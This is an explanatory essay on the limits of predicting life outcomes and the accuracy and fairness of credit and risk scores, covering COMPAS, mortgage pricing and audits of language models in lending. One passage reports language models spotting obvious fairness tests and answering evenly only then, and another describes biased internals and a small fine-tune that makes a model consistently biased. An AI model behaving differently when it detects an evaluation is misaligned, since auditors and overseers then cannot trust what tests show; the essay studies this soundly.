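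People can find a persuasive story to explain almost any grade once they know it. The main interviewer didn't know the child's grades, which reduces this problem, but the families did. Other children lose a parent and keep up at school, so even a model with data on the death could not have predicted Bella's grades with certainty.

Collecting more variables reduces irreducible error, but makes it harder to learn what each combination of facts means. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived.

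### Repayment and death

Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to work better over very short periods, or when an earlier outcome is a good guide to a later one. Credit scoring benefits from both, because a lender usually looks one or two years ahead instead of six, and people who have missed payments are more likely to miss others. At the German furniture shop that Berg and colleagues studied, the credit bureau's score and the web traces together had an AUC of 0.736. Fuster and colleagues (2022) obtained an AUC of about 0.85 when predicting which American mortgages would default within three years. Their machine-learning model's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of logistic regression.

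Machine learning made a much bigger difference to predicting deaths in Denmark. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) describe life2vec, a model trained on national registers of work, income, addresses and hospital visits. It treats each record as a short sentence made of codes, such as a job, a town and an income level, and a person's life as a series of these sentences. The researchers first trained it to fill in hidden codes, as some language models are trained to fill in hidden words. They then trained it to predict whether people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from January 2016, based on their records from 2008 to 2015.

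Savcisens and colleagues compared it with other methods on a test sample of 100,000 people. The first column of figures shows a type of correlation between predictions and deaths, adjusted for people whose fate was unknown. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the method predicted correctly.

| Method | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
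| life2vec | 0.41 | 79% |
| Older type of neural network | 0.37 | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 0.15 | 64% |
| Life tables | 0.06 | 56% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

The 79% is easy to misread because, as with benefit fraud, the base rate is low. If 20 in 1,000 people die, a model that is right for 79% of those who die and 79% of those who survive correctly predicts 16 deaths, but also predicts death for 206 people who survive. In an earlier version of the paper, Savcisens and colleagues note that life2vec had given a very low probability to some of the deaths that occurred, including two from accidents and one from a heart attack. They also rule out using the model for decisions about individuals.

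"Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives" contrasts its results with those of the Fragile Families Challenge, and it does show that detailed records can greatly improve some predictions. But a hospital diagnosis is a much more direct sign of approaching death than any survey answer at age nine is of grades at 15. When the paper's model predicted who would emigrate from Denmark, the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was only 0.17. The choice of outcome therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of data.

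### Have larger datasets and newer models moved the limit?

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some outcomes can now be predicted more accurately, but not life events in general. In the closest successor to the Fragile Families Challenge, more than 150 people tried to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child, using either a detailed survey or population registers. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) reports that accuracy was modest with both. Even the best models fell short of the limit set by chance in conception and pregnancy. The survey, which could cover intentions and feelings that the registers could not, worked slightly better, and combining the two helped only a little.

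Sivak and Stulp doubt that the main problem was having data on too few people. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) supports their view, since its registers covered about 5.9 million Dutch residents.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (October 2026), a broader test, also found low predictability across many areas of life. Its machine-learning procedure was hardly better than a simple one. This makes it less likely that the Fragile Families organisers had picked six unusually difficult outcomes, though a single survey can't show how accurate predictions from other data would be.

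Language models can use records that older methods handled badly. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turned register entries into written life histories and found that language models could use them to predict house moves. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. An essay is a sample of someone's reasoning and vocabulary, so it is much more closely related to their cognition and education than a childhood survey is to an eviction. More powerful models will probably extract more from such texts, but they won't have information about a death or job loss that happens after the records end.

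### When the record is wrong

A model can also fail because someone's file contains another person's debt or a bill they have already paid. In the largest official study of such errors, reported in 2012, the FTC had a nationally representative sample of American consumers check their reports from the three big credit bureaus and dispute anything that looked wrong. One in five got at least one report changed.

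An FTC study of 1,001 people found that 26% had at least one credit report error that might affect their score, and 5% had errors that could have led to worse terms for a loan or insurance, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*. The credit industry preferred to count reports instead of people, which gave a rate of 2.2%. The 5% and 2.2% figures can both be right, because each person has three reports and a serious error may be in only one. The 5% figure is more relevant to someone applying for a loan, since the lender may use the report with the error.

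In a follow-up study, the FTC found that most people who had reported an unresolved error after a dispute still believed something in their file was wrong. This was the last study in its series, so there is no newer official figure. In 2024 Consumer Reports and the campaign group WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their reports. About 44% found a mistake, and about 27% found one that could damage their credit. These rates are higher than the FTC's, but they don't show that files have got worse, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer and nobody verified the errors.

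Mistaken identity can be especially harmful. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report included a warning that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names with the list. The lawsuit that followed covered 8,185 people with such a warning in their files, and TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses.

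Stale entries can be false, such as a repaid debt still listed as open, or true but old. American credit bureaus may report most missed payments for seven years. An old missed payment may still help predict default among borrowers as a group, but it is poor evidence about someone who missed it while in hospital and has paid on time since.

Credit files are much more reliable than data brokers' marketing segments, which often get even a person's sex wrong. When a lender tests its score on real customers, the test uses the same faulty files, so the measured accuracy already reflects their errors. The average accuracy the lender reports can be correct even while the errors fall heavily on a few people.

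### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) argues that low accuracy is only one of several problems with predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and deciding how to treat them on that basis. The paper examines eight uses, including in criminal justice, child protection, hiring and lending, and finds the same problems repeatedly.

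First, a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court hearing, but that doesn't mean the judge should jail her, because she might come if someone reminded her. Second, the data often measure something other than what the decision-maker cares about. Police records, for example, show arrests instead of crimes. Third, the people a model scores may differ from those in its training data. Durham's HART, for instance, did worse in live use than in its first test.

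Wang and colleagues add that life outcomes are hard to predict, that accuracy can differ between groups and that people change their behaviour to suit the score. Proper appeals also need staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system overcomes these problems before anyone treats it as legitimate. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions to help organisations judge whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether their data suit it.

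The argument is weaker for lending than for policing or child protection. A lender wants to predict whether customers will repay, and every year it can check whether they did, at least for the people it accepts. Child protection workers may never learn whether a child they left at home came to harm.

### Are people any better?

Defenders of scoring reply that someone has to decide, and that human judgement is often worse. Comparisons of the two go back at least to Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of parole in Illinois, which *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas and experts did about equally well in many of the studies, and experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%.

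Similarly, Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) found that an automated system for American mortgages predicted default better than human underwriters did, so it could approve more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had underserved.

Evidence from the courts is more divided. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using a model instead of judges for bail decisions could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 40% with no increase in crime, according to Lundberg and colleagues. But that figure depends on an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed an experiment in Wisconsin in which a judge saw risk scores for a random selection of cases. The scores didn't make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and following the scores alone would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's.

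It is also important to compare scores with simple rules. Dressel and Farid (2018) tested COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts, on about 1,000 defendants. Its predictions of whether they would reoffend were right about 65% of the time, compared with 67% for the pooled answers of small groups of people recruited online. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people did worse than algorithms when they didn't immediately learn whether each answer was right, as in real courts. Salganik and colleagues advise officials to test a complex model against both a simple one and human experts, and to ask whether any gain is worth the cost.

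Sometimes neither a person nor a model needs to make a prediction. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that missed hearings fell by about a fifth when New York City texted defendants about their court dates. The city could send everyone a reminder without first predicting who was likely to forget.

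## Do scores treat some groups worse, and can that be repaired?

A score can be equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of mistakes about them. The best-known dispute over this is about COMPAS, the score used in American courts that Dressel and Farid compared with guesses by people recruited online.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. It counted anyone who scored 5 or more as flagged. The table uses the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

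| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of all defendants flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders flagged | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were flagged almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, countered that a flagged Black defendant was about as likely to reoffend as a flagged white one, so a judge could read the score the same way for both. Chouldechova (2017) confirmed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both groups. ProPublica replied that things look very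 different to the people wrongly classified as future criminals.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset included too many reoffenders, and that 36.2% of defendants had reoffended within two years, not 45.1%. The correction lowers the score's precision, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its charge.

Dressel and Farid found that age and previous convictions alone predicted about as well as COMPAS, which raised a separate doubt about whether courts needed a commercial product. The developer, by then called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of these are not used to predict risk. That corrects the description of COMPAS, but it doesn't show that COMPAS predicts better than age and previous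 convictions do.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the four rates are tied together. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. Of these, p × N reoffend, and the score correctly flags p × N × (1 − false negative rate) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who don't reoffend gives:

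false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 20% of group A and 40% of group B reoffend. The table shows one score for group A and three possible scores for group B.

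| | Group A | B: same precision and false negative rate as A | B: same precision and false positive rate as A | B: same false positive and false negative rates as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 200 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 240 | 90 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 77.5% | 40% |
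| False positive rate | 10% | 26.7% | 10% | 10% |

The first score for group B wrongly flags a much larger share of its innocent members. The second avoids this by missing more than three quarters of its reoffenders. With the third, a flag means an 80% risk in group B but only a 60% risk in group A, so a judge who treated all flagged people alike would be too harsh on group A.

In the Florida data, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would have produced a ratio of 1.63. The lower false negative rate for Black defendants widened the gap, and the score's slightly higher precision for them narrowed it.

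*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. A score can be calibrated for both groups, have the same average for reoffenders in both, and have the same average for non-reoffenders in both only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Better technology is unlikely to make predictions perfect, given how poorly models predict most life events.

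The base rates may be wrong, because ProPublica counted arrests, not crimes. Suppose half the people in each group reoffend, but police catch 40% of the reoffenders in group A and 80% of those in group B. The records will show base rates of 20% and 40%. A score can then be perfectly calibrated to the records while treating group B as twice as risky, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Checking the score against more arrest records would not reveal the problem.

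Northpointe's reply therefore answers the charge that COMPAS exaggerated Black defendants' risk of arrest, but not the charge that Black defendants who did not reoffend bore more of the harm. How much that matters depends on what courts do with the score. If a flag added ten months to a defendant's sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend on average about two months longer in prison than white defendants. If a flag instead brought a place on a support programme, the reoffenders whom the score missed would have the most reason to complain, and it missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones.

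### Who pays more for a mortgage?

American lenders rejected 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home purchase loans in 2023, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to discrimination, because the applicants also differed in income, debts and savings.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data that included the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. These systems don't use race, but they were less likely to recommend approving minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Observable differences in risk explained most of the gap in rejection rates. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, at least partly because lenders could see risks that the researchers could not.

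Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied interest rates on mortgages guaranteed by the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies set a fee for the risk of default, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders bear little of that risk, so they have no obvious reason to charge different rates to borrowers with the same fee for default risk. But Black and Latino borrowers still paid more, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Including government-insured loans, the difference cost them over $450 million a year.

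An earlier version, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), put the gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for home purchases, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 loan. It put the total cost at $765 million. The estimates differ between versions, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Online lenders that relied on algorithms had similar price gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though smaller gaps on some government-insured loans. They seemed to do better on approvals. NBER, an American economics research organisation, summarised the 2019 version in *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, which reports that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. An algorithm can still produce a price gap without data on race,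 for example by charging more to customers who seem unlikely to compare offers.

Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) dispute that such price gaps show discrimination. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower interest rate. If white borrowers do this more often, they will have lower rates even when everyone gets the same offers, so comparing interest rates alone can exaggerate the gap.

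### More powerful models and emptier files

Fuster and colleagues' machine-learning model predicted American mortgage defaults slightly better than logistic regression. It made some borrowers look safer and others riskier, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to be among those who looked safer. In a simulated market, switching to the new model widened the differences in interest rates between groups.

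This could happen in two ways. A flexible model might infer a borrower's ethnicity from a combination of permitted facts. It might also capture real patterns that a simpler model misses, such as a low income being much riskier when combined with a large loan. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the second, so hiding ethnicity more thoroughly would not have prevented it.

A model's accuracy also depends on its data. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to data on their homes, mortgages and backgrounds. They judged whether rejected mortgage applicants were good risks by how those applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. VantageScore 3.0's AUC, a measure of how well it predicted default, was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

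A score that is less accurate for one group can create a gap in acceptance rates even when both groups are equally risky. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 5% risk of default and half have a 25% risk, and that a lender accepts anyone below 10%. If the score shows the true risk of each person in the first group, the lender accepts half of them. If the score contains no information about the second group, everyone in it appears to have the average risk of 15%, and the lender refuses them all, including the half whose true risk is 5%.

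Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model could close the gap in credit score accuracy between minority borrowers and others. They built separate models for each group and gave minority borrowers more weight in training, using both conventional methods and machine learning, but the gap barely changed. About half of it came from differences in credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people it had been inefficient to refuse.

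The problem can perpetuate itself, because someone who is refused a loan today has a thinner file tomorrow.

### What if a language model judges the application?

Some lenders are considering language models, mainly to read documents and free text. Conventional models usually predict default better from tables of figures, but a language model's biased reading of a bank statement or letter could still affect the credit decision.

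Early experiments found clear racial bias in AI lending recommendations. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania gave leading models loan applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. The models recommended rejecting more Black applicants and charging them higher interest rates. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested how five models set interest rates. When the models had little other information about the loan, three showed a racial gap at least as large as the raw gap of 13.1 basis points found in human lending. Adding facts such as the applicant's debts generally reduced the gaps.

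Newer models do better in the most comparable tests. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks covered lending, hiring and medical triage, and only the applicants' names hinted at their race and gender. No difference between groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. For lending, they could rule out a gap in ratings as large as the one an earlier study found in charitable aid, but their test was too imprecise to rule out a similar gap when models ranked applicants against each other.

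The models favoured whichever applicant came first, and this order mattered at least as much as the applicants' names. The models also detected obvious fairness tests, always ranking four applications equally when only the names differed. The researchers therefore had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality.

Neighbourhood data produced much larger gaps in a test of older, smaller models. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had rejected. Each model received every application twice, once with figures for the applicant's own neighbourhood and once with figures for a mostly white neighbourhood nearby with a similar income level. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but only 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to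 come from white ones. Mistral-7B's decisions hardly changed, but it gave more reasons for rejection when the figures were for a minority neighbourhood. Applicants may think they have to fix every problem listed before they can apply again.

The test itself partly caused these gaps, because the researchers told the models what percentage of residents belonged to minorities. A lender could leave that figure out. Instructions to the model are a less reliable remedy. When Agarwal and colleagues told the models to be fair, or to ignore the neighbourhood altogether, the gap sometimes grew.

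Even a model that passes such tests may contain associations that could affect its decisions later. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's open model Gemma 3 pairs of mortgage applications with typically Black or typically white names. The model treated the applications equally, but its internal calculations differed. When the researchers amplified this difference inside the model, they could reverse nearly all of its decisions in some cases. The changes were much stronger than any a name alone would cause, so the experiment doesn't show that the model discriminates in normal use. The researchers could also make the 12-billion-parameter model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 additional parameters, which is more worrying for lenders that adapt models to their own needs.

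Tests also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked four language models to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. All four favoured graduates of elite universities. A year later, companies had withdrawn or replaced three of them. The fourth, available under the same name, still favoured those graduates, but the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. A lender that rents a model would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

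### Does it help to leave out race and sex?

The simplest remedy is to remove protected traits from the data. This stops a model from treating two people differently only because one is recorded as Black, and it is easy to explain to customers. But the underwriting systems that Bhutta and colleagues studied made recommendations that differed by race, even though the systems never used race. Removing every proxy as well would leave a lender with very little information for judging applicants, since even income and savings are somewhat correlated with ethnicity.

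Leaving a trait out of a score can also hurt the group that the omission is meant to protect. Among Broward County defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who reads the score the same way for both sexes will overestimate women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Without separate scoring, some women here will be held in jail because men with similar records reoffend more often, though supporters of equal treatment may object to scoring men and women differently.

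Restoring protected traits to credit scores would help less. Blattner and Nelson found that it made scores only slightly more accurate, because the main problem was missing information in credit files.

### What do separate cut-offs cost?

A lender can also keep its score and use a different cut-off for each group. Suppose the online shop, which loses €600 per default and earns €100 per repaid sale, has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the score is calibrated for both.

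| Predicted risk of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 300 |
| 15% | 300 | 300 |
| 30% | 100 | 400 |

The shop makes money only on people whose risk of not paying is below about 14%, so a single cut-off for both groups accepts only the people in the first row. They make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The shop turns away 36% of the people in group A who would have paid, and 65% of those in group B.

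If the shop also accepts people from group B with a 15% risk of default, it accepts 60% of each group and turns away 34% of the people in group B who would have paid. Of the 300 extra customers, 45 default, which loses the shop €27,000, and 255 pay, which earns it €25,500. Treating the two groups almost equally therefore costs the shop only €1,500.

The 300 people in group A with a 15% risk have a stronger objection than the shop does, because the shop refuses them while accepting people from group B who are just as likely to pay. The change may also harm the 45 new defaulters, who end up with a debt and a worse credit file. Defaults would rise quickly if the shop went further, because each additional customer from group B would have a 30% risk. US law also generally does not let lenders set cut-offs by race.

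### Can developers find a fairer model that is just as accurate?

Models with the same overall accuracy can score many individuals differently. One credit model might rely on how long people have lived at their address and another on whether they pay their rent on time. If both have an AUC of 0.78 but the second rejects fewer minority applicants who would have paid, the lender can use it to reduce the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers can search for such a model by training hundreds of versions with different attributes and settings, then comparing their accuracy and gaps. They need to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity to measure the gaps, but the chosen model doesn't have to use ethnicity when scoring applicants.

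This is the easiest remedy to defend, because every applicant still faces the same formula and cut-off. But Chouldechova's identity still applies. When base rates differ, even the best model in the search will have unequal error rates or unequal precision. A model may also look fair in tests by luck, especially if developers pick it from hundreds. In Amsterdam, developers corrected the bias in a welfare model, but it changed direction when they tried the model on real applications.

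The best alternative model is often slightly less accurate, and people disagree about how much accuracy a lender should give up. The American online lender Upstart let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model for fairness. The monitoring ended in 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart should adopt an alternative with smaller racial gaps and somewhat lower accuracy. Lenders have a reasonable case for resisting large losses of accuracy, which lead to more defaults and more wrongly refused applicants, but they have a much weaker case for not looking for alternatives at all.

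### Better data for people with thin files

Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that new information would help minority borrowers more than a new formula would. The obvious candidates are rent payments and the cash-flow data that FinRegLab tested. Unlike separate cut-offs, better data can help a lender accept more good borrowers in a disadvantaged group without refusing equally safe people in other groups.

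The estimate that equal precision would halve the approval gap comes from a simulation, and no one has yet made the scores equally precise. Better data would also hurt some people. In the example of the two equally risky groups, it would let the lender accept the safe half of the second group. But if the lender accepted anyone with an estimated risk below 20%, it would already be accepting everyone in that group, and better data would lead it to refuse the riskier half. Similarly, reporting rent to credit bureaus can help tenants who always pay on time and harm those who fall behind.

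This remedy would reduce applicants' privacy, because a year of bank transactions can reveal a person's health, religion and relationships. A lender could instead build up a repayment record from small experimental loans like those Durand suggested, but people with thin files would then have to start with small amounts.

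## What is wrong with scoring people even when it is accurate?

Better models and more accurate records would resolve many complaints about scores, but some objections apply even when the records are correct and the predictions well calibrated. For example, someone may think that an insurer has no business looking at her shopping list, or that a debt she repaid years ago should no longer count against her.

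### Judging Lena by what other people did

Lena, who wanted to buy a refrigerator in instalments, has never missed a bill, so she could complain that the shop is holding other people's defaults against her. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, an ambitious woman makes a similar complaint, "Don't judge me by my group!", about a prospective employer who expects women to leave work to raise children.

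The usual reply, which Schauer (2003) develops in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, is that all evidence about people relies on generalisation. A landlord can infer something about next month from sixteen years of paid rent only because people who have always paid usually keep paying. References and exam results work the same way. If judging people by what similar people did were always wrong, nobody could hire or lend.

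Philosophers have therefore tried to define the duty to treat people as individuals more narrowly. According to Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), a decision-maker fulfils it by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. Munch and Knudsen test this in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* with an invented college official, Parker. He barely looks at Muhammad's CV and rejects him because his name suggests an ethnic group with a higher crime rate. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, Parker is at fault because he ignored better evidence, but a shop that has no better evidence than Lena's score does not wrong her by using it.

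Eidelson objects in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that this view treats a particular kind of disrespect as just a failure to be careful with evidence. He bases the duty to treat people as individuals on respect for autonomy. Decision-makers may generalise, he accepts, but they must give weight to how a person has shaped her own life and must not treat her future choices as already settled. This explains why a payment record seems fairer than a Mosaic code: the record reflects Lena's choice to pay her bills, while the code reflects her neighbours' habits, which she did not choose.

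Munch and Knudsen reply that someone can violate a person's autonomy, for instance by locking her up, without overlooking her individuality. They think the duty is to notice people as agents, which requires evidence about their beliefs, desires and intentions. Asking Lena why she moved would provide some of that evidence.

All three accounts are stronger objections to crude segments than to scores based on a person's own conduct. But they are also reasons to collect more information. The shop could treat Lena more as an individual by reading a year of her bank transactions, and she might reasonably prefer that it didn't.

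### A shopping list at the insurer

Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that people want information about them to move in ways that fit the setting where they gave it, and that they rarely want to keep it from everyone. Each setting has norms about who may share what information about whom, with whom and on what terms. A patient tells her doctor about her drinking on the understanding that the doctor will use the information to treat her, and giving it to her employer breaks that understanding.

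A supermarket might sell its loyalty card records to a health insurer. Shoppers let the supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts. The sale gives those records to a new recipient for a new purpose, so it breaches the norms of shopping. For Nissenbaum, this makes the sale suspect but not necessarily wrong. The judgment also depends on whose interests the new use serves, and whether it supports or damages the purposes of the settings involved. The sale could lower premiums for people who buy vegetables, but it could also make smokers hesitate to buy nicotine gum, which would work against the purpose of health care.

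The shopper's agreement to the card's terms is a weak defence of the insurer if she could not have foreseen the insurer's use of her data, or if refusing would have meant paying more for food. A better defence is that existing norms can be bad, and that new uses of data sometimes help people, as when a record of rent payments helps a tenant get a loan. Nissenbaum's second step allows for this, but it requires a judgement about what health care or lending is for, and people disagree about that.

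In 2008, the FTC accused CompuCredit, which issued credit cards to Americans with poor credit, of failing to tell customers that it cut their limits based on where they used their cards. Its model counted payments for things such as marriage counselling and tyre repairs as signs of risk. The company settled. Disclosure alone would not have met Nissenbaum's objection, and it might have discouraged couples from seeking counselling. The EU's ban on social scoring includes a related test of whether the data come from an unrelated context.

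### Power that customers can't return

Gandy's *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) examines the power that scoring gives organisations. The title refers to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards could watch every inmate without being seen. Gandy describes how companies identify people, classify them and assess their value. They then make their best offers to the most valuable people and ignore the rest, who may never learn what they missed. People can't easily refuse to take part, because they need jobs, loans and insurance. More accurate sorting increases the companies' advantage, because they learn more about their customers without customers learning any more about them.

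Competition answers Gandy only if companies judge people differently. When one shop refused Lena, another with a cut-off of 500 would have accepted her. If three lenders each refuse 20% of applicants for unrelated reasons, fewer than 1% of applicants are refused by all three. If the lenders use the same score and cut-off, 20% are. Even if that score is calibrated, some of those people would have paid, and every lender refuses them. Creel and Hellman (2022) similarly argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that when many organisations use one system, even an arbitrary rule can shut a person out of a large part of life.

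Citron and Pasquale (2014) focus on secrecy in *The Scored Society*. They argue that because scores can decide whether people get work, housing or credit, the people scored should have protections like those that courts and public authorities must offer. They want regulators to be able to test the systems, and individuals to be able to see and challenge their results. They also suggest tools that show people how a hypothetical change would affect their score.

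Companies reply that openness helps cheats and gives away trade secrets. Cheating is less of a worry in ordinary lending than in fraud checks, and SCHUFA has published a complete table of points. But openness does little about Gandy's complaint, because Jonas, the 22-year-old with 674 SCHUFA points, can check every point and still can't negotiate over what the points should count for.

### How an advantage comes to look like merit

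The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that scores themselves have become a source of inequality. In *Seeing Like a Market* (2017), they call the advantage a person gains from a good digital record "übercapital". Because the record consists of the person's own behaviour, the rewards seem deserved, even when money or luck made the behaviour possible.

Suppose two people each borrow €10,000 for five years. One has savings from her parents and has never missed a payment. She is charged 5% interest and pays €189 a month. The other once fell behind after losing his job, so he is charged 15% and pays €238 a month. Over five years he pays almost €3,000 more. The higher instalments also make him more likely to miss another payment, which would make the score's prediction correct. SCHUFA's table can also reward family wealth, because it awards 55 points for a mortgage, which people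 can get more easily if their parents provide the deposit.

Lenders can fairly answer that they didn't cause the initial inequality and that someone has to cover the extra defaults. Some people with little money also build excellent records, which can give them opportunities that once depended on knowing the right people. Fourcade and Healy's argument undermines the claim that a high score proves good character, which matters when landlords and employers read scores that way, but it doesn't show that the lender's price is wrong.

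### Living for the score

People who know what a score rewards may change how they live, and sometimes that is the score's purpose. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) found that American drivers who let their insurer monitor them braked hard about 21% less often after six months, which probably means they drove more safely. These drivers had volunteered, so others might respond differently.

Other changes improve only the score. In the United States, a cardholder can add another person to an account as an "authorised user", and the account's history can then appear in that person's credit file. Parents use this to help their children. Companies also began to sell places on strangers' old, well-run accounts. The buyer gains years of good history without paying any of the bills, and lenders who trust the score underestimate the risk. FICO changed its formula to limit the effect.

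The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) showed this in an experiment in Kenya. They paid smartphone users if an app classified them in a certain way, for instance as high earners, and many users changed how they used their phones. The researchers could partly protect their model by relying less on behaviour that is easy to fake.

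Scoring people on attributes that are hard to fake makes the score more robust and protects the lender, but it can make things worse for the people scored. The hardest attributes to fake include age, family background and years at one address. People can do little to change these in their favour, so a score based on them would leave almost no way to improve a bad rating. Those who complained that SCHUFA penalises moving home were objecting to such a criterion.

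### What happens when old defaults disappear

A bad record can hold people back long after they have recovered. Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, note that practically all industrialised countries limit how long credit bureaus may keep negative information. Most bad marks last three years in Sweden, six in Britain and 15 in Brazil. Economists have used changes to such rules to measure the effects of bad marks.

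The Swedish evidence comes from a computer upgrade that changed when credit bureaus deleted records of missed payments. The bureaus had to delete each record after three years, but until 2003 they did so only on 31 December. From October 2003 they deleted each one exactly three years after it was made. People who defaulted in February 2000 therefore kept the record almost eight months longer than people who defaulted in February 2001, and neither group could have known this when they defaulted.

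Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, followed 15,232 such people, all of whom had used a pawnbroker. They compared people who defaulted early in 2000 with those who defaulted early in 2001, then subtracted the difference between people who defaulted late in those years, for whom the new rule changed little. Earlier deletion raised the share employed for the whole year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%. An extra year with the mark cost people about $1,000 in wages, roughly four times what it cost them in credit.

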